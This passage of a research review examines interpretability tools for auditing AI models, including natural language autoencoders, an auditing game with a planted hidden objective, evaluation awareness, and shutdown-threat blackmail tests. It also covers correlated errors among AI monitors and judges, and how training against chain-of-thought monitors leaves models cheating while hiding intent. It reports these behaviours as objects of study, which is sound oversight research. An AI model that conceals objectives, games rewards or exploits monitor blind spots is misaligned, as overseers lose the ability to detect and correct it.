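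Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA descriptions identifying this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. It didn't reliably help in any version of the game.

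The NLA gave a clear advantage, but agents with one still failed at least 85% of the time. It helped them find the idea that connected the model's odd behaviours, but not significantly more of the behaviours themselves. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents with a rubric that the researchers had extended to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable because the earlier rubric had undervalued such evidence, but it probably helped agents with an NLA more than the others.

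### Why the NLA's starting point mattered

Neither the NLA's nor the SAE's training data mentioned the fictional paper, but both halves of the NLA began as copies of the flawed model, whose weights already held knowledge of the paper. The SAE started without that knowledge and could learn only concepts that appeared often enough in the activations it was trained on. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that an SAE helped in this game only if its training data included the synthetic documents. The game therefore compares the tools' starting points as well as their methods.

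The text about reward-model bias also has two possible explanations. The activation may have encoded that idea, or it may have encoded only chocolate and recipes, and the verbalizer added the rest from its own memory of the paper. An auditor would reach the right answer about this model in either case, but the model was representing the bias as it wrote the recipe only if the first explanation is correct.

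*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a better test of whether a verbalizer reads information from a model's activations or guesses it. The researchers trained verbalizers on four ordinary models. They then added small sets of extra weights to each model, trained to make it hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and applied the verbalizers unchanged. The verbalizers had never been trained on a model with a secret, so they couldn't have known the words in advance. The comparison used only positions where the text was identical for every secret, so the text couldn't reveal which word a model had.

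At these positions, the verbalizers named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's secret word at most 2.8% of the time. Naming a word is therefore evidence that it is this model's secret, with a likelihood ratio of at least 4. The difference must come from the activations, because everything else was the same. Another model is a much stricter baseline than a random network, because the models differ in little except the secret.

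So an NLA doesn't always have to start from the flawed model. But a fictional paper, unlike an ordinary word, is not already in every verbalizer's vocabulary, so an auditor who suspects that a model learned something unusual in training has more reason to start from that model.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for most of the secret words tested. In a broader set of audits, the autoencoders scored within half a grade point of activation oracles on average, and well above an investigator who could only talk to the model. But their success rate at finding secret words didn't rise steadily with model size. It was higher for Qwen2.5-7B than for Gemma-3-12B, and higher for Gemma-3-27B than for Llama-3.3-70B, so a developer can't assume a rate measured on one model will hold for another.

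### Planted flaws and natural ones

Anthropic calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. One reason for caution is that the agent's instructions told it the model was misaligned. The win rate is therefore a kind of true-positive rate, with no matching false-positive rate. An auditor of a new model also needs to know how often the agent would report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

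The planted flaw is also unusually easy to describe. It has a title, a list of errors and a body of documents that discuss it, so a verbalizer can identify it in a few words. If a model gradually learned to please its graders from millions of small rewards, there might be no document describing the flaw and no phrase for the tool to produce. Narrow training can also leave unusual traces in a model's activations, as Karvonen and colleagues pointed out. But Anthropic's researchers trained their model to conceal its objective, and many models with natural flaws will have had no such training. Planted flaws could therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the win rates can't show which.

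For comparison, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 had a flaw that arose naturally. They sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the right language long before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the prompt contained the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

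Researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is strong validation because the confirmation came from a record outside the model, and nobody had planted the flaw. But the model wasn't hiding anything, and one success doesn't show how often an NLA's suggestions are wrong.

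### Checking whether a reading moves as predicted

Researchers can test a tool without knowing the true answer by changing something that should affect the answer and checking whether the tool's output shifts in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to test whether an NLA can detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They couldn't observe what Opus 4.6 believed, but they could change its situation in ways that should make it more or less likely to believe it was being tested.

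The researchers chose 50 random tokens from each response and used a language model to judge whether the NLA's description of each token expressed awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. The judge's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. A separate judge checked whether the model had expressed such awareness in its written output.

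The first check compared 16 evaluations with real use. By the NLA-based measure, the model counted as aware of a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. In real use, it was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai and 4% (2 of 50 transcripts) for Claude Code. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate for Claude Code could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation rate just above 5% isn't clearly different from it, but the rates of 16% and 26% are more convincing.

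They then steered the model's activations along a direction for evaluation awareness, which they found by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations, steering toward awareness raised the NLA-based measure and steering away from it lowered the measure. In three other evaluations from the model's audit, stronger steering away from awareness steadily reduced both the NLA-based measure and the model's written mentions of testing.

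The third manipulation made the prompts more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a formal multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory and wanted to identify it. On all 11 evaluations, the measure stayed the same or fell, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that the measure responds to something related to testing, which many useless tools would not do. It is less clear what that something is. Descriptions counted as showing awareness included "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise that a task looks like SWE-bench without believing that anyone is testing it.

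The comparison with real use doesn't separate these possibilities, because evaluations differ from real conversations in both format and purpose, and the rewritten prompts also changed both. Steering, which is closer to Franklin's surrogate signal, added information about testing to the activations, and that information appeared in the NLA's text. This doesn't show that the same kind of text reflects a belief without steering. A better test would keep the format fixed and change only the purpose, for instance by having a student ask for help with a question copied from a benchmark. If the NLA's text still mentioned an evaluation as often, it would probably be describing the format.

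### The blackmail test

In one evaluation, the researchers had partial ground truth because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The evaluation tests whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. This was the only evaluation in which the rate of written suspicion was above 5%. The NLA-based measure gave a lower rate, so the tool missed cases that anyone could have found by reading the transcripts.

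Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, since 50 tokens are a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If the model expressed suspicion in 60 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 36% of the time. But they also found that the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not express awareness, so reading more tokens might not have helped much. Either the tool missed a belief that was present, or the model's activations represented the suspicion only briefly. The researchers can't tell which without knowing what the model believed at those tokens, which is what the NLA was meant to reveal.

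They therefore warn that the measure is relative. It can help compare evaluations or conditions, but a figure of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time. The figure also depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If each token's description had an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning a test, researchers would count 5% of transcripts as showing test awareness after reading 10 tokens, 22% after 50, and 63% after 200.

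Anthropic's announcement is less careful, stating that NLAs indicate the model "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" in SWE-bench Verified. Most readers would take this as an estimate of how often the model knew it was being tested. The experiments support only the weaker claim that descriptions of the model's activations mention testing much more often on SWE-bench than in ordinary conversations.

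## Tools that share an origin with the model they examine

The NLA behind these figures is closely related to the model it describes. Both halves began as copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and learned their style from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge how many of the NLA's statements about ordinary text were true.

A tool and a model have a shared causal history if the same weights, data or teacher helped shape both. Sometimes researchers build the tool from the model itself. An NLA starts with everything the model has learned, while probes and SAEs start without that knowledge and learn from the model's activations. In other cases, the tool is another model that may have started from the same base model, learned from much the same web text, or imitated the same teacher model. This is usually the case when a developer uses one of its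 own models to monitor another.

### Two explanations for agreement

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle for such cases in a book published in 1956. Suppose two events A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), and neither causes the other. According to the common-cause principle, some earlier C then caused both, and among cases with the same C the correlation disappears:

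P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

For example, two newspapers may print the same wrong casualty count because both bought the story from one news agency. A reader who already knows what the agency wrote learns nothing more about the casualties from the second newspaper.

Two monitors may both pass a coding agent's transcript because the agent did nothing wrong. But both may also have learned from the same text that deleting a failing test is a normal way to tidy up code. They would then pass the transcript even if the deletion was misconduct.

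Reichenbach's condition suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers can look only at transcripts known to contain misconduct and check which ones each monitor misses. If the facts were all that connected the monitors, their misses would be independent within this group, so if they miss the same transcripts more often than chance predicts, something else connects them.

Two monitors can miss the same cases without sharing an origin. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained this by noting that some inputs are hard for every version. Correlated misses therefore show that a second monitor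 adds less than it seems to, but they don't identify the cause.

### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss a share p of bad cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the monitors always miss the same cases). The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases and their misses are independent, 1% of bad cases get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055). Each monitor then catches only 45% of the bad cases that the other misses, compared with 90% when the misses are independent.

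A second clean reading is less reassuring when both monitors tend to miss the same cases. If 5% of models conceal misconduct, and each monitor misses 10% of those models and independently flags 2% of honest ones, one clean reading lowers the probability of concealment to about 0.53%. A second lowers it to 0.05% if the misses are independent, but only to 0.30% if their correlation is 0.5.

Adding more related monitors may hardly help. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which some faults defeat every component that shares a certain part. A fraction γ of bad cases gets past every monitor, and each monitor independently misses a fraction q of the rest. The chance that k monitors all miss a bad case is then γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. The example with a correlation of 0.5 fits this model if γ is about 5.3% and q is 5%.

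| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.28% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 5.26% |

In this model, adding one monitor whose misses are independent helps more than adding any number of related monitors. But a correlation of 0.5 doesn't prove that such a blind spot exists. If the correlation arose only because some cases are harder than others, additional monitors could keep catching some of the cases that earlier ones missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the value of γ calculated this way is an upper bound.

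Survey statisticians use a related formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are equivalent to, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so monitors with a correlation of 0.5 are never equivalent to more than two independent ones.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

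Even models with unrelated origins can agree on errors more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Comparing different pairs of models gives better evidence about the effect of shared origins. On the Hugging Face data, pairs from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On HELM, the company effect was only 2.2 points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

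Choosing a monitor from another company therefore only partly solves the problem, and models from different companies can be very similar. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

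similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, monitors will become less independent of the models they check as both improve.

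Models also judge similar models more leniently. Earlier studies had found that language models favour their own outputs, so the developers of some leaderboards did not let models judge themselves. Goel and colleagues tested whether this removes the bias. Nine models, without access to the correct answers, judged whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this arises because similar models may also be more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that Llama-3.1-70B was right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

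Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without favouritism. They used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong.

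A monitor that relies on its own judgement of what is acceptable could be lenient in the same way towards a related model's misconduct. These experiments used exam questions, so they don't show how large the effect would be for misconduct.

Panels of judges have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges gave only as much information as 2.18 independent ones, even though, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note, they came from seven model families. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and this applied to unanimous verdicts too. If those ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of responses, treating the 1,000 votes as independent observations makes the evidence look much more certain than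 it is.

That second panel also gives a rough idea of how much a shared origin matters. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average for different models was 0.24. The correlation between different models was thus nearly two-thirds of that between the near-identical judges, and it may come from hard questions or from training text that most models share.

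A majority vote can't fix errors that most voters make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. By comparison, if 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

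### Whose knowledge a verbalizer reports

A language model that describes another model's activations also encodes many facts about the world. If it is given an activation about the United States and outputs that the currency is the dollar, that fact may come from the activation or from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting the examined model's internal states but not by prompting that model.

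One study tested two methods that came before NLAs. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an untrained verbalizer, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage. The first test used questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question. High scores on this benchmark are therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reads privileged information.

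Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations. An ordinary language model that received only this reconstructed text answered about as well as LIT on most of the questions. LIT could therefore have succeeded by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two sources, the researchers taught the target model facts about invented people that the verbalizer had never seen. In one version, each person's attributes matched the associations of their name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among people, and in a third they used made-up names and attributes. The table shows how often the answers gave the right country of origin.

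| What the target model had learned | Verbalizer's model, without activations | LIT, with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when someone could guess the country from the name. With the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than those the target had learned. An investigator who saw only the 72% figure could easily have concluded that LIT was reading the target's knowledge.

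Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, teaching made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should then have scored zero. Averaged over six attributes, LIT scored about 27%, and about 24% when both models had learned such facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain part of both scores. But the score was no higher when the target knew the facts, so a correct answer was almost no evidence that the target knew them.

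Another possible explanation for these failures is that the activations the verbalizer received did not contain the answers, even though the target could answer questions about the made-up people. A linear probe trained on the activations did only about as well as LIT.

The experiments with secret words showed that verbalizers can read activations, and these results don't rule that out. But the secrets were ordinary words that the verbalizers had already learned, while the made-up attributes were new to them. A verbalizer may recognise familiar concepts in an activation but not unfamiliar ones, in which case its description will favour concepts it has already learned.

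### False statements in an NLA's descriptions

NLAs may share their target's expectations because of how they are trained. To create the summaries for the first stage of training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, instead of simply summarising it. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer learned from these summaries before it learned to reconstruct activations, so it started from another Claude model's guesses about what a model is thinking.

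The researchers studied the errors by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. They used Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable statements about the text from the NLA's output and classify each as true or false and as general or specific. Statements about the theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the output correctly identified the subject but wrongly included a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as part of the text.

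That mistake is what one would expect if the verbalizer had filled in a likely name from its own knowledge of the subject. But Opus 4.6 may also have been representing the source as something that could come next, in which case the statement correctly describes the activation even though it is wrong about the text. Checking the text can't distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that true claims were more likely than false ones to appear at several positions. Recurrence is therefore some evidence for a claim, but the ten descriptions aren't independent. They come from one verbalizer and from activations that share most of their context, so a theme that leads the verbalizer to a wrong detail once may do so ten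 times.

Researchers also tested whether the reconstructor can identify false statements. If a statement doesn't match the activation, removing it from the description should do little harm to the reconstruction. On average, removing true statements did more harm than removing false ones, but the results for individual transcripts were noisy. Removing false statements related to the subject also did more harm than removing unrelated false ones. This fits the reconstructor's origin as another copy of the same model. It probably has the same associations, so a wrong but expected name can still help it find the right region of activation space. The share of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

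Two copies that train together could also develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader can't see. The researchers tested this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes harmed the reconstruction much, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order.

All these checks concern statements about the input. Nobody has shown that themes are also more reliable than details in descriptions of what a model intends.

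### An agent with scrambled results

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that do interpretability research. In each task, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on parts of a smaller language model and described what each part did. GPT-5 then judged whether the descriptions matched the ones human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well across six tasks.

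The best-known task concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 about this task without letting it run experiments, it listed attention heads by number and described their functions. GPT-5 also remembered the published findings. The agent's agreement with the human experts may therefore have come from the publication, which both models had probably seen in training. The agent's transcripts gave little sign of this, because it never mentioned recognising the task and its descriptions mostly used different terms from the publication.

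To find out how far the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues secretly replaced each result with a mixture:

(1 − α) × the real result + α × a randomly rearranged version of it

The agent's accuracy barely changed when α was below 0.7 but dropped substantially above that level. If the agent were only repeating what it remembered, changing α should have made little difference, so memory alone can't explain its success.

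This insensitivity to moderate noise is ambiguous. Suppose an experiment shows that an attention head gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the rearrangement moves that 0.9 to an unrelated word. At α = 0.5, both words have a probability of about 0.45, and the agent can easily pick out the one that appears in the sentence. At α = 0.7, "Mary" still has about 0.27. The agent may have found the real pattern in the noise, or it may have used its memory to decide which pattern to look for. Complete scrambling is more informative, because any accuracy above guessing at α = 1 can't come from the experiments. The researchers ran this test on only one task, so it doesn't show how much the agent relied on memory in the others.

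The researchers also propose a check that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the smaller model's predictions. On all five tasks where they tried this, the agent's groups of similar heads scored better than random groups but worse on average than the experts' groups. The check can show whether a grouping fits the model, which matters more to someone who wants to use the explanation than where it came from. It can't show where the explanation came from, because an agent that had memorised the experts' groups would also pass.

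### The debunking argument

Some philosophers argue that if evolution gave people their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped them survive, people would hold them whether or not they were true. This is known as a debunking argument, and a similar one applies to tools that share an origin with a model:

- A shared origin explains why the tool gives this readout.
- The shared origin would have led to the same readout even if the target claim had been false.
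- A readout that would have appeared either way is no evidence for the claim.
- So the readout is no evidence for the claim.

The first premise is often at least partly true, and the third describes a likelihood ratio of 1, so most of the dispute is about the second, which doesn't follow from the first. Two thermometers from the same factory may both show 30 degrees. Their common design explains why they use the same scale and might both read two degrees too high, but the temperature of the room explains why they show 30 and not 20. To debunk their readings, someone would have to establish that they would still have shown 30 in a cold room.

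Defenders of tools built from the model can also argue that a shared origin may give access that no outsider has. Li and colleagues' results offer some support. When they trained Ministral, a different company's model, to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of question, while a Llama verbalizer scored between 41% and 84%. Ministral knew most of the answers and did slightly better than Llama when given the text, so it apparently couldn't recover even the input from Llama's activations. In the auditing game, too, the NLA's inherited knowledge of a fictional paper helped investigators find a hidden objective they usually missed without it.

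But being a copy doesn't guarantee such access. In one set of experiments, models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data. A copy could also inherit the target's faults, so the verbalizer of a deceptive model would start with the same deceptive tendencies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may still report honestly, because training rewards it for conveying everything in the activation. This is reasonable, but they present it only as a possibility.

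A readout is good evidence if it changes with the fact while the shared origin stays the same, and debunked if it does not. The secret-word experiments met this condition because researchers gave copies of one model different secrets and the verbalizer's descriptions changed accordingly. LIT did not meet it in the experiment with made-up people, where its accuracy was about the same whether or not the target had learned the facts.

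How far such a tool can be trusted also depends on the claim its output is used to support. The verbalizer in the auditing game inherited its memory of the fictional paper from the model, so its text is good evidence of what the model had learned but weaker evidence of what the model was representing at a particular token.

In the macro case, the phrase about a "trick" may reflect what Claude Mythos Preview was representing, or the verbalizer may have supplied it as a plausible reason for writing a false flag. The debunking argument is a good reason not to rely on the phrase alone until researchers test the verbalizer on a related model that writes the same flag for an innocent reason, but it doesn't show that the phrase is false.

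### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors report their independence as a grade instead of simply declaring it. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 in each of three respects.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The audited agent itself |
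| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator, host or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates records before committing to them |
| 3 | A third party with enforceable rights of access | No component that learned from data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

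The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because exploiting one weakness is enough to get an undeserved good result. A regulator's audit would therefore get a 0 if it used the audited company's model to examine the agent's own account of its actions. If a developer won't disclose where its model came from, the audit can get at most a 1 for shared components.

Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine an agent that checks invoices and misses a problem because of a hidden instruction in a supplier's note. They calculate that an internal team using an agent from the same model family would find and report the problem 5.9% of the time, compared with 77% for an outside firm with another vendor's model, fixed rules and tamper-proof records. Both figures depend on assumed error rates, so they illustrate how much independence could matter rather than measure its actual effect.

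The best auditor by this standard may be a simple program, such as a script that checks for missing test files, because it shares no training with the agent. But it may still read the same incomplete log, and it detects only what somebody wrote it to detect.

The scale measures independence, not how much an auditor can see. An audit that relied only on an NLA would score poorly on shared components, but the NLA's origin may help it detect something that an unrelated tool would miss. NLA output and independent evidence can therefore work together, as when the training data confirmed what the NLA had suggested about Opus 4.6's answers in Russian.

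## When readings influence the model being read

Even an auditor that shares nothing with a model can get misleading readings if earlier readings have changed the model. Researchers usually measure a monitor's error rates on models that its readings haven't influenced. Those rates may no longer apply once developers use the readings to train a model or to choose which version to release, or once the model detects that it is being observed.

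Any of these can make a flawed model more likely to get a clean reading. A clean reading is then weaker evidence that a model is sound, even though the monitor works as before.

### Training on the monitor's verdict

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever earned a high reward. If developers reduce the reward when a monitor rates the model's reasoning as suspicious, a model that cheats can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing suspicious reasoning. The monitor's suspicion score falls in both cases, so the drop doesn't show which one happened.

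OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's models often wrote outright that they were going to cheat on coding tasks, and that a second language model could catch them by reading the chain of thought. When researchers penalised such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the chain of thought no longer revealed the intent behind it. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that training rewards a model's outputs for looking acceptable, so reasoning that nobody grades may still contain what the outputs leave out, such as an intention to misbehave.

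Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested how much a low score is worth after such training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems where it could earn the reward by cheating, and penalised it according to one of three monitors. All three had separated cheating from honest answers moderately well beforehand, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. Two of them monitored the written reasoning, and the researchers ran the training three times with each, changing only the random seed. Hidden tests that played no part in the training showed how often the final models cheated:

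| Monitor used in training | Median monitor score | Answers that cheated, in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning monitor | 0 in every run | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Second reasoning monitor | 0 in every run | 9%, 13%, 93% |

In these six runs, a median score of zero was equally likely whether the model cheated occasionally or nearly always (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it doesn't help tell the two apart. The third monitor, an activation probe, scored close to zero from the first recorded step, and the model cheated in more than 95% of answers in every run. During training, the probe read a different position in the text from the one where the researchers had validated it. A monitor that passes its validation test can therefore still measure nothing useful in training.

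The experiment used a small model and only weakly limited how far training could change it. Zhou and Tao cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which honest behaviour did appear when the limit and the penalty were both strong enough. So training against a monitor doesn't always produce concealment, but finding out whether it has requires a separate check of behaviour.

Developers have also trained on reasoning by accident. OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but in 2026 it discovered that it had done so in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating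 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with the analysis. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had a similar problem in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This may be one reason Mythos Preview never mentioned a grader in the macro case, but models also leave such things out without any training on their reasoning.

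In September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines for the evidence developers should have before they continue a frontier training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats documenting this evidence as a step towards safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one guideline, automated graders should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, to keep models from learning to evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

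This rule removes the most direct pressure but not all of it. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which grading only the outputs led models to obscure their reasoning, even on new tasks. However, OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale of the frontier models it tested. Those tests came before GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor.

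### Choosing a model by its readings

A developer can make a reading weaker evidence without using it as a reward. Suppose a model fails a check, so the developer changes something and checks again. If the change didn't remove the flaw, the model gets another chance to pass despite it.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a flawed model passes a check with probability 0.1 and a sound model passes with probability 0.95. One pass then favours soundness by 9.5 to 1. Now suppose developers may alter and recheck the model up to ten times, the flaw survives every alteration, and the checks are independent of each other. The probability that a flawed model eventually passes is

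1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A sound model is almost certain to pass eventually, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. The table shows what happens with other limits on the number of attempts. The last column assumes that 5% of models are flawed to begin with.

| Attempts allowed | Flawed model eventually passes | Sound model eventually passes | Ratio in favour of soundness | Probability of a flaw after a pass |
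|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 19% | 99.75% | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 41% | Almost 100% | 2.4 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | 1.5 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% | 1.1 | 4.4% |

These ratios apply to someone who knows only that the model passed within the limit. Knowing how many attempts failed changes the conclusion considerably. A flawed model first passes on the third attempt with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%, and a sound model with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.24%. If the alterations can't remove the flaw, a first pass on the third attempt therefore favours a flaw by about 34 to 1. A developer that reports only the final pass leaves out the failures, which are the most informative part of the record.

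The assumption that the flaw survives is pessimistic, because developers alter a model in order to repair it. Suppose a model is definitely flawed and the alteration has a 50% chance of removing the flaw. If the altered model passes, there is about a 90% chance that it is sound. If the alteration has only a 10% chance of working, that figure falls to about 51%. A pass after a repair can therefore be trusted most when the developer has a reason, apart from the pass itself, to believe that the repair worked.

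The table assumes that attempts are independent, so its figures could be too high or too low. If the developer changes nothing relevant and the check always gives the same result for the same flaw, repeating it doesn't make a flawed model more likely to pass. But if each alteration makes the model better at passing without fixing the flaw, the chance of passing is higher than the table shows. For example, if that chance starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points after each failure, a flawed model would pass within five attempts about 85% of the time, compared with 41% if the chance stayed at 10%.

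Choosing among separately trained models weakens the evidence less than rechecking one model does. If a developer tests ten unrelated models once each and releases one at random from those that passed, the pass still favours soundness by 9.5 to 1, because each model had only one chance to pass. But if all ten are versions of one model and share a flaw, the developer may be choosing the version whose flaw the check happened to miss.

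A very strict check can also remain useful evidence after a fair amount of selection. Ten attempts can raise the chance of a wrong pass by at most a factor of ten, provided that altering the model between attempts doesn't make any single attempt easier to pass. If a flawed model passes only once in a thousand attempts, its chance of passing at least once in ten is about 1%, and a pass still favours soundness by about 100 to 1. Reinforcement learning is a much greater threat than ten rounds of checking because it can use the monitor's verdicts on thousands of transcripts, and each update can make the next transcript more likely to pass.

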